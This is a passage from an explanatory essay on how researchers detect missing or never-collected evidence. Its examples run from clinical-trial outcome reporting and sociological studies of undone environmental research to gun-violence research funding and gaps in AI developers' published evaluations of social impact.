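The team also checked whether it could detect bias, using 62 trials from categories E to H. It had rated 18 of them as high risk, and the trialists' answers confirmed bias in seven. Of the 44 it rated as low risk, 43 were free of bias. Kirkham and colleagues describe the categories as highly sensitive, and the high-risk ratings did identify seven of the eight biased trials. But 11 of the 18 high-risk ratings were wrong, so such a rating is better treated as a reason to ask the trialists than as a finding of bias.

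All these figures depend on what trialists were willing to say. The team emailed 167 trialists and heard from 65. Some of those who had hidden a result may have ignored the email or denied hiding it.

### What trialists say about missing outcomes

Reviewers can tell unmeasured outcomes from unreported ones more reliably if they have the protocol, the plan written before a trial starts. Smyth, Kirkham and colleagues (2011), in *Frequency and reasons for outcome reporting bias in clinical trials*, compared 59 protocols or similar documents with the published results, then interviewed the trialists about the differences. The plans listed 419 outcomes, of which 69 were missing when the main results came out. The trialists had never measured 13 of these, had measured 26 without analysing them, and had analysed 30 without publishing them.

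The 13 unmeasured outcomes came from five trials. The researchers mostly said that the data were too expensive or complicated to collect, or that they lacked the time and money for less important outcomes.

The reasons for leaving data unanalysed were more varied. Some trialists had too many gaps in their data or were waiting for a laboratory. One described taking samples in 40-degree heat in a place with no electricity. But in four of the 17 trials with unanalysed data, the main result had influenced the decision not to analyse the rest. One team had found no effect and left its blood samples in a freezer, certain that they would show nothing. Another found that its treatment did harm and never analysed whether it also affected how many people could go on living independently. These decisions resemble strategic non-collection, except that the data already existed.

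In 16 trials, the trialists had analysed outcomes but not published them, and Smyth and colleagues judged the omissions biased in 15. Most of these trialists thought a finding of no difference was uninteresting or not worth the space, and Smyth and colleagues believe few meant to deceive. One team deliberately withheld a significant increase in harm because it worried how people would understand the finding. "So we buried it," the trialist said. The trialist had already presented the finding at two scientific meetings, so a thorough search of conference records might have found it.

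Trialists had collected at least some data on 56 of the 69 missing outcomes (81%). In the ORBIT check, by contrast, seven of the 11 results that the team suspected trialists of withholding did not exist. The findings probably differ because the ORBIT team relied on what researchers in a field usually measure, while Smyth and colleagues knew what each trial team had planned to measure. A specific plan is much better evidence that data exist. But a count based on plans leaves out every question that nobody planned to study, so it can't show how common uncollected evidence is overall.

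The interviews also provide weak evidence about industry-funded trials. Only 22% of invited trialists took part, and the rate was lower for industry-funded trials (18%) than for non-commercial ones (31%). Thirteen trialists agreed to an interview but could not share their protocols because of restrictions from industry funders.

Trial plans can also be misleading. In *The natural history of conducting and reporting clinical trials*, Smyth, Jacoby and colleagues (2015) draw on the same interviews and quote a trialist who included an outcome mainly because funding reviewers might have objected to its absence. The trialist considered it irrelevant and left it out of the publication. Another said the protocol "fades" as a trial goes on. Only two trialists could base their choice of outcomes on a formal consensus in their field. Most relied on clinical experience or expert advice, which makes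 it harder for an outsider to guess what they measured. Partly for this reason, Kirkham and colleagues recommend core outcome sets, which are agreed lists of what every trial in an area should measure.

### What registration makes visible

Outsiders often can't get a trial's protocol, so trial registers make part of the plan public. Trialists enter the trial and its planned outcomes in a database such as ClinicalTrials.gov, which dates the entry. According to *Why clinical trial outcomes fail to translate into benefits for patients*, an international committee of medical journal editors requires them to do this before the first patient enrols. Anyone can then check whether the trial was published and whether the publication includes every planned outcome. However, an entry shows only what trialists planned to measure, and sometimes they don't measure it.

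A register can also help show why a result is missing. Pool, Ruiz del Portal Luyten and colleagues (2024), in *Dissemination and outcome reporting bias in clinical malaria intervention trials*, found no peer-reviewed article for 193 of 544 registered malaria trials (35.5%). Their breakdown by status implies that 141 of the 193 were completed and eight stopped early. Another 18 were listed as "withdrawn", which on ClinicalTrials.gov means they ended before anyone enrolled, and the remaining 26 had an unknown status. The completed trials almost certainly produced data, some of which may have appeared on the register or on a conference poster, but the withdrawn trials had no results to publish.

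Comparing a trial's register entry with its publication only works if trialists register on time. In the malaria study, 129 trials were registered after the first patient had enrolled and another 70 after the trial had finished. Someone who registers a finished trial can leave an outcome with an unwelcome result out of both the entry and the publication, and the two will match. Even so, Pool and colleagues found that the main outcomes in the register differed from the published ones in 222 of 466 publications (47.6%). They did not judge whether the changes were justified.

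Registration is also of little use unless somebody compares the entries with the publications. Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019), in *COMPare*, did so for every trial that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in 2015. Only 29 of the 67 trials had a public protocol from before the trial, so they used the register for the rest. Checking each trial took one to seven hours. They counted a changed outcome as correctly reported if the trialists had openly declared the change. By that standard, the trialists had correctly reported 76% of their planned main outcomes and 55% of their secondary ones. They had also added 365 outcomes without saying that these were new.

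The COMPare team sent the journals a correction letter for each of the 58 trials with discrepancies. The journals published 23, and two journals rejected every letter they received. In a second COMPare paper, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) analysed the replies from trialists. One team said that its missing outcomes, which included costs and quality of life, would appear in a later article. Another defended its choice of outcomes by pointing to several registers and protocols that disagreed with one another. When a trial has more than one plan, trialists can cite whichever matches what they published.

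A search can also miss a result that was reported. Goldacre and colleagues know of two outcomes that they wrongly marked as missing because the trialists had described them in different words from the plan. That is a tiny share of the 756 discrepancies they found, but they needed several people to check each trial to keep it so low.

### Why funnel plots miss studies that never began

When reviewers suspect that whole studies are missing, they often draw a funnel plot. Each dot is a published study. Its horizontal position shows the size of the effect the study found, and its height shows the study's precision, which depends mostly on how many people took part. Large studies tend to give similar answers, while small ones scatter widely on both sides, so the dots form an upside-down funnel. If researchers don't publish small studies with disappointing results, the wide end of the funnel will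 have fewer dots on one side. Statistical tests can measure how lopsided the plot is.

A lopsided plot may have other causes, such as small trials enrolling sicker patients, who benefit more from the treatment. Missing studies also make the plot lopsided only if they are missing because of their results, which is a more serious problem for finding uncollected evidence, since a study that never began has no results. If nobody studies the question, there is nothing to plot. If 40 teams plan similar trials and 20 of them lose their funding before they start, for reasons unrelated to the treatment, the remaining 20 trials will scatter about as evenly as all 40 would have.

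The last step in the magnesium example can't show whether studies are missing either. Reviewers choose a number of missing studies and calculate the largest bias these could have caused. Dwan and colleagues found that it would take four unpublished studies to overturn the finding that intravenous magnesium improves children's lung function. The calculation also assumes that researchers ran the missing studies and held back the results, whereas a study that never began might have favoured magnesium.

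## How sociologists and health researchers map and count missing research

Reviewers of clinical trials usually start from a trial that took place and ask what its report leaves out. A study that never began has no report, so researchers have to count missing research by comparing existing work with an independent list, rate or map, called a comparison standard. SemiAnalysis, for example, compared published safety results with a list of 857 Chinese model releases. The choice of standard can create or remove a gap, so it matters who chose it and whether a different one would give the same answer.

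### Asking people which research is missing

Frickel and colleagues built their account of undone science on four projects in which researchers interviewed scientists, officials and campaigners, or worked alongside them. In one, Jeff Howard studied the dispute over industrial chlorine around the Great Lakes. He interviewed 27 people, including American and Canadian regulators, campaigners and industrial chemists, for an average of about an hour each. He also read industry and campaign material, scientific articles and testimony to Congress.

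The two sides disagreed about which research was missing because they disagreed about how to regulate chemicals. The chemical industry and federal officials judged chemicals one at a time and restricted those proven harmful. Greenpeace and the International Joint Commission, a US-Canadian advisory body, wanted to presume that the whole class was dangerous. This table adapts Howard's summary.

| Approach | Research that people do or would do | Research that stays undone |
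|---|---|---|
| Judge each chemical separately | Government identifies unsafe chlorine chemicals case by case | A systematic search for all the unsafe ones |
| Judge each chemical separately | Industry develops more chlorine chemicals | Systematic development of alternatives without chlorine |
| Presume the whole class dangerous | Industry develops alternatives without chlorine | Industry picks out the chlorine chemicals that are both essential and safe |

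If the campaigners were right that searching systematically for unsafe chemicals was impossible, a list of untested chemicals would be a poor standard for comparison, because no government could work through it. Identifying the essential and safe chemicals would be a much smaller job, since industry would only have to test the few it couldn't replace.

Howard's interviews and documents are good evidence of what each side thought was missing, but weaker evidence that the research was undoable, because that claim came from one side of the dispute. An outsider could check it by multiplying the number of substances by the money and laboratory time needed to test each one, then comparing the totals with what was available. Interviews also can't show which substitutes for chlorine would exist today if chemists had looked for them. One informant from the commission, who did not support its proposal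 to phase out chlorine, told Howard that society could live without chlorine but was in a way captive to its past. This admission is useful because it came from someone who disagreed with the campaigners, but it is one person's opinion.

Joanna Kempner and her colleagues interviewed researchers who had decided against doing a study. They held ten pilot interviews and 41 full ones, by telephone, with researchers at prestigious US universities, and asked about "forbidden knowledge", meaning research that scientists avoid because it is taboo, contentious or politically sensitive. Formal rules explained only part of what the interviewees avoided. More often, they had seen a colleague get into trouble and taken it as a warning. One researcher worked with mice and fruit flies but not primates because he feared attacks by animal rights activists. Some alcohol researchers wanted to run trials that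 taught alcoholics to drink in moderation, but believed the subject was taboo in the United States, where Alcoholics Anonymous had successfully promoted lifelong abstinence.

No search of publications could have found these missing studies, and the interviewees could also explain why they hadn't done them. But Kempner's team chose its fields to find the range of such experiences, so the 41 interviews don't show how common those experiences are. Interviewees might also have blamed activists for stopping studies they would never have done anyway, and the team doesn't report checking their accounts against documents such as abandoned grant applications.

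Researchers' reasons for avoiding a study matter to anyone trying to show strategic non-collection. The researcher who avoided primates feared how people would react to his methods, whatever the results. The alcohol researchers come closer to strategic non-collection, since a trial might have found that some alcoholics can drink in moderation. Many people did not want to hear that, but the researchers themselves wanted to know whether it was true.

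Lists of missing research also vary within a single movement. Some breast cancer activists think scientists badly neglect environmental causes of the disease. Between 1999 and 2006, Sahra Gibbon did fieldwork at a leading British breast cancer charity, including more than 45 interviews and five focus groups. Most of the charity's supporters raised money for genetic research, and many felt that lay people should not tell scientists what to study. Someone who used this charity's views to judge what research is missing would find no gap in environmental research, while someone who used environmental campaigners' views would find a large one.

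### Measurements that official records leave out

A gap in the official record can also mean that somebody measured the risk in a way the authorities don't accept. Between 2001 and 2003, Gwen Ottinger volunteered with two groups that helped people living beside refineries test their air. She also interviewed 13 people in California and more than 40 in Louisiana, including regulators and industry representatives. Residents sampled the air for a few minutes at a time, using cheap devices called buckets. To get a broad picture of air quality, regulators sampled for 24 hours every sixth day.

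Suppose a refinery releases benzene for ten minutes at 100 times the usual concentration. A bucket air sample taken during the release would show the hundredfold rise. A 24-hour sample would show an average of only about 1.7 times the usual level, and an agency that samples every sixth day would have a one-in-six chance of sampling that day.

In 2001 activists announced that a sample from New Sarpy, Louisiana, contained 29 times the legal limit of benzene. Jim Hazlett, a state air quality official, objected to claims of this kind because the legal limits apply to averages over hours or a year. He was right that a sample taken over minutes can't show a breach of an annual limit, but annual averages hide what residents breathe during an accident. After residents of nearby Norco found high concentrations with their buckets, Shell began an extensive monitoring programme there. Frickel and colleagues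 point out that this programme also concentrated on long-term averages. The residents' question about short peaks therefore remained unanswered, and a map that marked Norco as "monitored" would hide that gap.

Ottinger's fieldwork shows how a measurement can fail to answer the question people care about. The fieldwork can't show whether the refineries made anyone ill, since that would take health data as well as air samples.

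Ohio's rules can cause volunteers' water-testing results to be overlooked. *Using Institutional Ethnography to Examine the Social Organization of Absence* (McCauley, 2014) describes 19 interviews with people in volunteer water-testing groups around Cincinnati. Institutional ethnography starts from people's everyday experience and traces the outside rules and documents that shape it. The important rules here were those of Ohio's Credible Data Program, which sorts water data into three levels and lets regulators use only the highest. Two relatively well-funded groups had reached the middle level, and estimated that renewing their certificates took 80 hours of staff time a year. The state had stopped running training for the upper levels because of budget cuts, and a private five-day course cost $3,975.

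McCauley found that even the groups without certificates followed the state's procedures and had scientists overseeing their work. Anyone who counted only the data that Ohio's regulators can use would therefore conclude that some streams were untested when volunteers had tested them. However, McCauley had not yet interviewed the officials who ran the programme, and they might have had reasons to distrust the results.

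### Methods for studying something that isn't there

By 2014 sociologists had many theories about missing knowledge, but Frickel (2014), in *Absences*, argued that they had paid too little attention to method and offered ten considerations for studying absences empirically. Gaudet (2014), in *Absence and Presence in Science*, takes up several, including measuring how an absence relates to its surroundings, explaining its causes, comparing multiple cases, and watching for new absences that the research creates.

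Gaudet suggests drawing a network of the people a scientist works with. One such network, around the head of a basic research laboratory, had no commercial or economic actors. The researchers could have overlooked someone, but interviews at the laboratory confirmed the absence. Gaudet also found absences in 25 of 26 cases in a study of how journals review papers. The one exception is useful because it can show that what was missing in the other cases was possible.

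Gaudet distinguishes active non-knowledge, the limits of knowledge that scientists take into account in their plans, from latent non-knowledge, the limits they don't. A list of open questions from a scientific review will contain only gaps that scientists have noticed, so anyone looking for latent gaps needs to compare existing research against a list from outside the field.

Croissant (2014), in *Agnotology*, proposes five properties for comparing cases of ignorance: how long a gap has lasted (chronicity), how finely one has to look to see it (granularity), how far it extends (scale), whether anybody intended it (intentionality), and how what exists relates to what people can know (ontology in relation to epistemology). Granularity matters a good deal for maps, since a city may have hundreds of soil tests while a particular street has none. Croissant also sees a difficulty in the asymmetry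 of explanation. A sociologist can ask about a completed study's authors and budget, but a missing study may have neither.

In *Studying Absences of Knowledge*, Hilgartner (2014) asks whether studying absences of knowledge is a difficult subfield or a basic sensibility. The answer affects whether looking for what is missing is left mostly to a few experts or done by anyone who studies knowledge.

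### Soil tests in New Orleans

Frickel's own example was New Orleans, where Hurricane Katrina flooded 80% of the land in 2005. Returning residents wanted to know whether the mud on their street was toxic, and the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) led a testing effort over the next year. In *Mapping knowledge investments in the aftermath of Hurricane Katrina*, Frickel, Campanella and Vincent (2009) used the agency's database to plot 952 sampling points and 106,405 tests on the city's 7,231 flooded census blocks, then compared the blocks by race and by income.

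They measured density (the number of sampling points per block), duration (the average number of days after the hurricane that teams took samples), and intensity (the average number of tests on each sample). This table gives their results for four kinds of block.

| Residents of the block | Share of flooded blocks | Share of sampling points | Average days after Katrina | Tests per sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
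| Under 20% Black | 14.7% | 7.8% | 108 | 89 |
| 40–59% Black | 4.9% | 4.7% | 153 | 60 |
| 80–100% Black | 41.9% | 67.7% | 160 | 113 |
| No residents | 27.0% | 12.5% | 101 | 138 |

Earlier research on the EPA had led Frickel and colleagues to expect more testing in richer, whiter neighbourhoods, but they found the reverse, with the most sampling points in the poorest areas. This supports the method, because it shows that mapping can produce results the researchers didn't expect.

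Testing varied widely around the averages. Much of the extra testing took place in a few poor, mostly Black neighbourhoods with known hazards, such as a former landfill and an abandoned pesticide depot. Frickel and colleagues argue that residents there may have learned little from the results, and that people in other Black neighbourhoods gained nothing from them. The least-tested areas were among those repopulating fastest, so most people who came back had no direct information about their own block.

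Frickel and colleagues chose the comparison standard themselves. They had no data on how much residents in each area wanted to know, so they assumed, as the EPA had, that demand for information was the same throughout the flooded residential areas. The results change considerably under a different standard. Mostly Black blocks had about three times as many sampling points per block as mostly white ones. But the mostly Black blocks also had more people on them, with nearly 65% of flooded residents compared with 13% on the mostly white blocks. Per resident, the mostly Black blocks had about 1.7 times as many sampling points. If the standard were the likelihood of contamination, heavy testing around an old pesticide depot might not look excessive.

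The duration and intensity measures can also mislead. An area visited once, eight months after the storm, would score higher on duration than one visited repeatedly in the first two months. Early samples were tested for about 195 substances, but when teams returned to 32 contaminated "hot spots", they tested each new sample for only one or two of arsenic, lead and benzo(a)pyrene, a pollutant linked to cancer. The racially mixed blocks had the fewest tests per sample, probably because teams had gone back to them more often. Official summaries mentioned tests for 200 substances, but no sample in the city was tested for all 200.

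Some blanks on the map are places that teams visited but didn't sample. In the last round, covering New Orleans and a neighbouring parish, teams visited 1,676 randomly chosen points and took samples at only 586 locations. At most of the others, they found too little sediment or the point was in a commercial or industrial area. The test database doesn't record where the visits without samples took place, so on the map those places look the same as places no one visited.

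Research can go missing without anyone intending it. Frickel and Vincent (2007), in *Hurricane Katrina, contamination, and the unintended organization of ignorance*, blame the ordinary practices of scientific disciplines and regulators, which produce knowledge with little attention to its local and historical setting. Evidence can also disappear after someone has collected it. Frickel, in *On missing New Orleans*, describes how knowledge of old industrial contaminants in the city may have become hidden and effectively lost over time. An investigator who found no current record of a contaminated site could easily conclude that nobody had ever known about it.

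### Water tests and gas wells

To check whether anyone is monitoring a particular danger, it is often better to compare the monitoring with a map of hazards than with a map of residents. A gas boom began in 2008 in Pennsylvania's Marcellus Shale, a rock formation. *Can Volunteers Pick Up the Slack?*, by Kinchy and Perry, lists hazardous waste water and soil erosion among the likely threats to streams. To find out who was testing the water, Abby Kinchy and her colleagues searched public databases for government monitoring and surveyed watershed groups about their own.

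Kinchy (2016), in *Lack of action from state and federal government means that community organisations*, reports that government agencies frequently or continuously monitored only 53% of Pennsylvania's watersheds in 2011. Her team then identified the 25 watersheds with the densest drilling, which had about one shale gas well per square mile by 2013. Five of the seven in the south-west of the state had no frequent or continuous government monitoring. The north-east had much more monitoring because of a multi-state commission that manages the Susquehanna River.

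This is stronger evidence of a gap than the New Orleans map, because the standard includes a plausible source of harm. *Fractured knowledge* (Kinchy, Parks and Jalbert, 2016) also found that the unmonitored areas did not match the patterns of race and income usually associated with environmental injustice. A researcher who looked only for those patterns could have missed the gap in the south-west.

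Much of the south-western gap closes if tests by volunteers and non-profit groups are counted. These groups monitored 12 of the 25 heavily drilled watersheds, mainly in the south-west, and were the only source of frequent or continuous data in 22% of watersheds across the Marcellus region. Kinchy doesn't think this monitoring is a full substitute, because some communities are much better equipped to do it than others and regulators seldom make real use of the results.

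The map also counts only frequent or continuous monitoring, so an agency's occasional tests of a stream would not qualify. Private tests by gas companies would not appear in a public database, so the map can't rule out unreported evidence. The monitoring data are from 2011 and the well counts are from 2013, so some gaps may have closed by the time the wells were there.

Kinchy points out that regions without long-term data are less able to tell how drilling has changed their water. Researchers could have tested a stream before the first well was drilled, but they can't collect that data now.

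### Counting gun research against deaths

Maps work for hazards that have a location. For a whole field of research, a count needs some way to estimate how many studies there ought to be. Stark and Shah (2017), in *Funding and Publication of Research on Gun Violence and Other Leading Causes*, used death rates. They took the 30 leading causes of death in the United States, leaving out vague categories such as "all other diseases". For each cause they counted papers in MEDLINE, a database of medical research, and added up federal research grants from 2004 to 2015. Then they fitted a line through the 30 points:

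$$\log(\text{papers}) = a + b\,\log(\text{death rate})$$

The regression finds the values of $a$ and $b$ that bring the line closest to the data. The line then gives the number of papers expected for a cause with a given death rate if it followed the general pattern. Because the regression uses logarithms, a cause with half the expected papers is equally far from the line whether the expected number is 100 or 100,000. Stark and Shah ran a second regression with funding in place of papers.

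| Gun violence research, 2004–2015 | Predicted from deaths | Actual | Actual as a share of predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | 38,897 | 1,738 | 4.5% |
| Federal funding | $1.4 billion | $22 million | 1.6% |

Gun violence stands out for how far it falls below the line. Relative to its death rate, it had the fewest papers of the 30 causes of death and the second-least funding, after falls. Many causes will fall below a line like this, so being below it is not in itself a sign of neglect.

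The regression line describes what funders and scientists typically do, which may not be what they should do. Nobody has shown that research ought to rise with deaths, and some causes of death may need more expensive studies or offer more questions that scientists can answer. Stark and Shah chose this standard, but their letter contains enough information to try others. Sepsis killed about as many people as guns did, so the two can be compared without a regression. Gun research received about 0.7% as much funding as sepsis research and produced about 4% as many papers. Counting years of life lost instead of deaths would probably widen the gap, since gun violence disproportionately kills the young.

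Comparing gun violence only with other injuries would narrow the gap, because injury research in general gets less support than disease research. Gun violence still had less funding and fewer papers than car accidents or poisonings. But falls had an even larger funding shortfall, which shows that research on a cause of injury can be badly underfunded without any political dispute about guns.

The choice of database could also exaggerate the gap. A criminologist who studies shootings may publish in a journal that MEDLINE doesn't cover, and a list of federal grants omits funding from private foundations. But to close the gap in papers, the other journals would need to contain more than 37,000 papers on gun violence from the same period. Stark and Shah also had to match official causes of death to research subject headings by hand, and they acknowledge that the match was imperfect. Such errors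 could shift the 4.5% by a fair amount, but they seem unlikely to account for the whole shortfall.

The funding figures suggest that most of the missing research was never done, rather than done and left unpublished. If federally funded researchers had done thousands of studies and hidden the results, the grants would still be on record. But gun violence had nearly three times as many papers per federal dollar as the two regressions predict. Some of those papers must have had other funding or none, so the figures don't prove that every study was published.

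### How timing can point to a cause

The regression measures a shortfall but doesn't explain it. A common explanation is a 1996 law that barred the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) from using its injury prevention money to "advocate or promote gun control". Congress later extended similar restrictions to other agencies, including the National Institutes of Health. The law did not ban gun research, but according to Ladapo, Rodwin and colleagues, in *Scientific Publications on Firearms in Youth Before and After Congressional Action Prohibiting*, it left CDC officials and researchers unsure what they could study and led to significant declines in funding.

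Ladapo and colleagues compared how the number of papers on firearms and young people changed after the law with how the numbers changed for other leading causes of death. Growth in research on the other causes indicates how much gun research would probably have grown without the law. For example, if papers on other causes doubled while papers on guns rose from 100 to 120, gun research would be 80 papers short of the 200 that the comparison predicts, even though it had grown.

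Those numbers are invented, but this is roughly what happened. Stark and Shah report that gun violence publications increased less than expected between 1991 and 2010. The law cut funding for gun research, but on this evidence the number of papers did not fall.

A comparison over time rules out some explanations that a single count can't. If gun violence had always been an unpopular subject, or one that mostly interested criminologists, that could explain why there were few papers both before and after 1996, but not why their growth fell behind afterwards. Something else that affected only gun research in the same years, such as a fall in shootings, could still explain the slowdown. If the slowdown began before 1996, that would count against the law as a cause. A recovery after the restriction eased would strengthen the case, because a rival explanation would then have to account for both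 the slowdown and the recovery.

We can infer less about motive from the timing. According to Ladapo and colleagues, evidence linking gun ownership to health harms triggered the law, so the unwelcome results came before it. This makes strategic non-collection by Congress plausible, although the law's wording concerned advocacy. But the researchers who stopped studying guns weren't necessarily avoiding bad news. Some may have lost their grants, and others may have feared losing them. Interviews like Kempner's with people who held CDC grants in 1996 could help separate these reasons.

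## Comparing what AI developers measure

Stark and Shah used death rates to estimate how much gun research there ought to be. Most AI risks have no equivalent of a death rate, so researchers often compare developers with one another. If one developer tested its model for some risk, the test was feasible, so infeasibility doesn't explain why a rival with a similar model published nothing about that risk. The same reasoning applies to a developer that used to publish a measurement and has stopped.

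A rival's published test helps to show that the missing evidence was feasible to collect, but it can't show that nobody collected it. It also makes it more likely that a developer that reported no result has one, because if most developers run a test, the silent developer probably ran it too. In the earlier worked example, that assumption made a hidden worrying result the most likely explanation for silence.

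The developers being compared must also be similarly able to make the measurement. A company with its own data centres can measure the electricity it uses to train a model, while one that rents computers has to get that figure from their owner. A test that a large company runs routinely may be too expensive for a university.

### What developers report at release

*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) covers 186 first-party reports released with new models and 248 sources published afterward. Outsiders produced 211 of the later sources and developers produced 17. The other 20 came from developers that tested both their own models and other companies'.

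The study covers seven kinds of social impact. It leaves out dangers such as biological weapons, so it can't show how thoroughly developers test for the risks in their safety frameworks. For each category, annotators scored how much detail a report gave:

- 0 if the report did not mention the category, or mentioned it only in general terms
- 1 for a vague statement, for example that the company checks for bias
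- 2 for a concrete result with little explanation of the method
- 3 for enough detail to understand the test and perhaps repeat it

They scored environmental and financial costs a little differently. A developer could get a 1 for reporting which chips it used and how long they ran, because a reader could estimate the costs from those facts.

Sixteen volunteers scored the items. When two people scored the same item independently, they gave the same score 85% of the time and were within one point of each other 96% of the time, so careless scoring is unlikely to explain the main results.

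This table shows how many of the 186 release reports scored 0 in each category. The last column gives the number of third-party entries. Each entry is one source's evaluation of one model in that category.

| Category | Release reports that scored 0 | Third-party entries |
|---|---|---|
| Bias and stereotypes | 125 (67%) | 465 |
| Sensitive content, such as hate speech | 93 (50%) | 1,388 |
| Unequal performance for different groups | 121 (65%) | 386 |
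| Environmental costs | 109 (59%) | 154 |
| Privacy | 154 (83%) | 162 |
| Financial costs | 100 (54%) | 164 |
| Working conditions of data labellers and moderators | 171 (92%) | 0 |

Only 15 release reports (8.06%) covered the people who label training data and moderate content, and no outsider covered them either. Outsiders can test a model for hate speech by using it, but using it won't show them what its labellers earned.

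Across all categories, first-party reports averaged 0.77 for detail and third-party sources averaged 2.64. Reuel and colleagues also ran a regression controlling for developer, country, organisation type and year. In six categories, the odds of a higher score were between 9 and about 106 times as high for third-party sources as for first-party ones. They say the difference holds in all seven categories, but there were no third-party entries on labour.

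### What a zero means

A score of 0 means that a developer reported nothing, but it may still have run a test. A developer that said it had not run an evaluation would also have received a 0 under the scoring rules. The 186 reports received 873 zeros out of a possible 1,302, and Reuel and colleagues found no case in which the developer said it had skipped the evaluation.

Some of the zeros were temporary. OpenAI released GPT-3.5 with no accompanying report and published fairness results about a year and a half later. Environmental figures for Google's Gemini 2.0 and Mistral Large came out between six months and a year and a half after the models did. Even after a late publication, readers can't tell whether a zero at release meant that the company had no results or that it hadn't published them.

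A score of 1 can be better evidence of an unreported result than a score of 0. If a developer says it checks for bias but gives no figures, then either the statement is false or someone at the company has seen a result. But annotators also gave a 1 to statements that a model *can* show bias, which a developer could make without testing anything.

### Why the gap between developers and outsiders looks so large

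The two averages, 0.77 and 2.64, exaggerate the difference between developers and outsiders. Reuel and colleagues scored every release report in all seven categories, including any it didn't mention. They found third-party papers by searching for phrases such as "evaluating foundation models on" followed by a topic, and kept only peer-reviewed ones. Papers found this way almost always contain an evaluation.

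Suppose a developer publishes a thorough study of hate speech with its new model and reports nothing else. The developer gets one 3 and six zeros, for an average of 0.43. A university that publishes the same study gets a 3.

Release reports from universities averaged 0.77, those from companies and non-profits 0.56, and those from government bodies 0.36. Weighted by the number of models, the overall average is about 0.56. The published overall figure is 0.77, so it seems to include reports that developers issued after release. These later reports would have to average a little over 2, and they seem to count only in the categories they cover. When developers' work is counted the same way as outsiders' work, most of the difference disappears.

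Another way to make the comparison fairer is to leave out the zeros. Where developers reported anything at release, their average is about 1.7. Outsiders still gave more detail, but the gap is about half as large. Some of the remaining gap probably reflects peer review, since reviewers expect authors to explain their methods.

The scores also measure only how fully someone described an evaluation, so a detailed account of a bad test would get a 3. The study is better evidence that developers leave many subjects out of their release reports than that outsiders do better research.

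### Which gaps the comparison can explain

Some of the widest differences between developers are in environmental reporting. This table gives average scores for six companies in five of the categories.

| Developer | Models | Bias | Sensitive content | Environmental costs | Privacy | Labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 15 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.13 | 1.27 | 0.67 |
| Meta | 8 | 1.50 | 1.75 | 2.75 | 0.50 | 0 |
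| OpenAI | 17 | 1.47 | 1.29 | 0.29 | 0.47 | 0.24 |
| Anthropic | 9 | 1.22 | 1.33 | 0 | 0.11 | 0 |
| Mistral | 11 | 0.27 | 0.45 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| xAI | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Meta scored close to the maximum for environmental costs across eight models, so a large developer can estimate what its training runs use and emit. Anthropic, Mistral and xAI all averaged zero, which means they didn't even name the chips and running time in enough detail to score 1. It is hard to see why they couldn't have done so. A full estimate of emissions is harder because a developer needs a data centre's location to tell how much of its electricity came from coal. One interviewee told Reuel and colleagues that some firms that rent out computers won't reveal even the zip code.

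Comparing a company's newer reports with its older ones removes some of these differences. Reuel and colleagues found that Meta reported on bias in detail for OPT, an early language model, and for the first two generations of its Llama models, but mentioned bias evaluations only vaguely for its most recent release in the study. The researchers found similar declines at Google and Anthropic. Meta had the staff and methods for the earlier reports, so it could probably have produced another. It may have stopped testing, stopped publishing the results, or decided that its old tests no longer measured anything useful.

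Environmental reporting also fell across the industry. The average score was 2.25 for models released in the third quarter of 2022 and 0.50 a year later. It had recovered to 0.79 at the end of 2024, but was down to 0.18 in the third quarter of 2025. Bias reporting dropped from 1.50 in early 2023 to 0.32 in the second quarter of 2025, then rose to 1.09 in the next quarter. These averages depend on which developers released models in a given quarter, and some early quarters include only four models, so the histories of individual companies are better evidence of a decline.

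AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, is a similar case. According to *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the company disclosed in 2024 that it had used between 570,000 and 760,000 kilowatt-hours of energy and emitted between 2 and 300 tonnes of carbon dioxide. In 2025 it disclosed neither figure. The company could clearly make an estimate in 2024, but its upper figure for emissions was 150 times the lower one. The earlier disclosure therefore supports a demand for another rough estimate, but it doesn't show that AI21 Labs could produce a precise one.

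### What interviewees say about the gaps

Reuel and colleagues interviewed ten people to find out why developers report so little. They describe the interviewees as representatives of model developers, but their list includes only five people at companies and two at non-profit organisations. Two others were at universities and one worked for a civil society group. The interviews lasted 45 to 90 minutes.

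Some interviewees blamed a lack of methods. One who evaluates models at a company said designing new frameworks was "incredibly time consuming", and one at a non-profit mentioned a staff shortage. Reuel and colleagues conclude that reporting on privacy and labour is sparse because reliable methods don't exist.

The comparison between developers only partly supports that conclusion. Developers reported something about privacy for 32 of the 186 models, and outsiders produced 162 entries on it, so some tests were available, even if they weren't very good. The paper lists established standards for labour, including the Fairwork principles from the Oxford Internet Institute, and a company doesn't need a new scientific method to find out what it pays its labellers. Lack of access explains why outsiders have published nothing about labour, but it can't explain why developers haven't either.

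Other interviewees said these subjects were a low priority. One company model designer said evaluations often run only if they help sell the product, affect business metrics or are required by regulation. The same person called bias "something we downplay" in the current political climate. By contrast, several interviewees said companies pay close attention to sensitive content because a chatbot that produces hate speech embarrasses its maker. This fits the scores, in which developers covered sensitive content more often than any other category.

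Another interviewee, who develops evaluations at a company, thought that firms avoid environmental reporting because the subject has become "touchy" and they don't want to look bad. A firm with that motive could have a full set of energy figures and not report them, whereas the low priority described by the model designer would keep a firm from running evaluations, leaving the evidence uncollected.

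If firms never calculate their energy use because they expect the figure to look bad, that would be strategic non-collection. Reuel and colleagues describe the decline in environmental reporting as deprioritisation, which could cover either strategic non-collection or withholding a known figure. Their evidence is enough to reject the idea that such reporting was impossible, but not to settle which of the other explanations is right.

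The study's interview guide had an optional section that included a question about whether an organisation had run evaluations that it did not report, and why. The published findings don't include a count of the answers. Such a count would have been the study's most direct evidence of how many zeros were for evaluations that had been run but not reported.

The interviews have other weaknesses. The research team found interviewees through its professional contacts and people those contacts suggested. Before asking why reporting was changing, interviewers showed them charts of the trends, which may have encouraged them to think of reasons for a decline they hadn't noticed. The interviewees are anonymous, so readers can't connect any explanation with a gap at a particular company. Some also described other firms, as when the model designer commented on how OpenAI and Anthropic treat sensitive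 content. The interviews are most useful as a list of plausible reasons to check against a particular company.

### What happens when developers are asked

Researchers can check whether a blank hides a result by asking the company to fill it in. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, an annual scorecard from a group of mostly US university researchers, has tried this. It scores developers on 100 indicators of how openly they describe their data, models and users.

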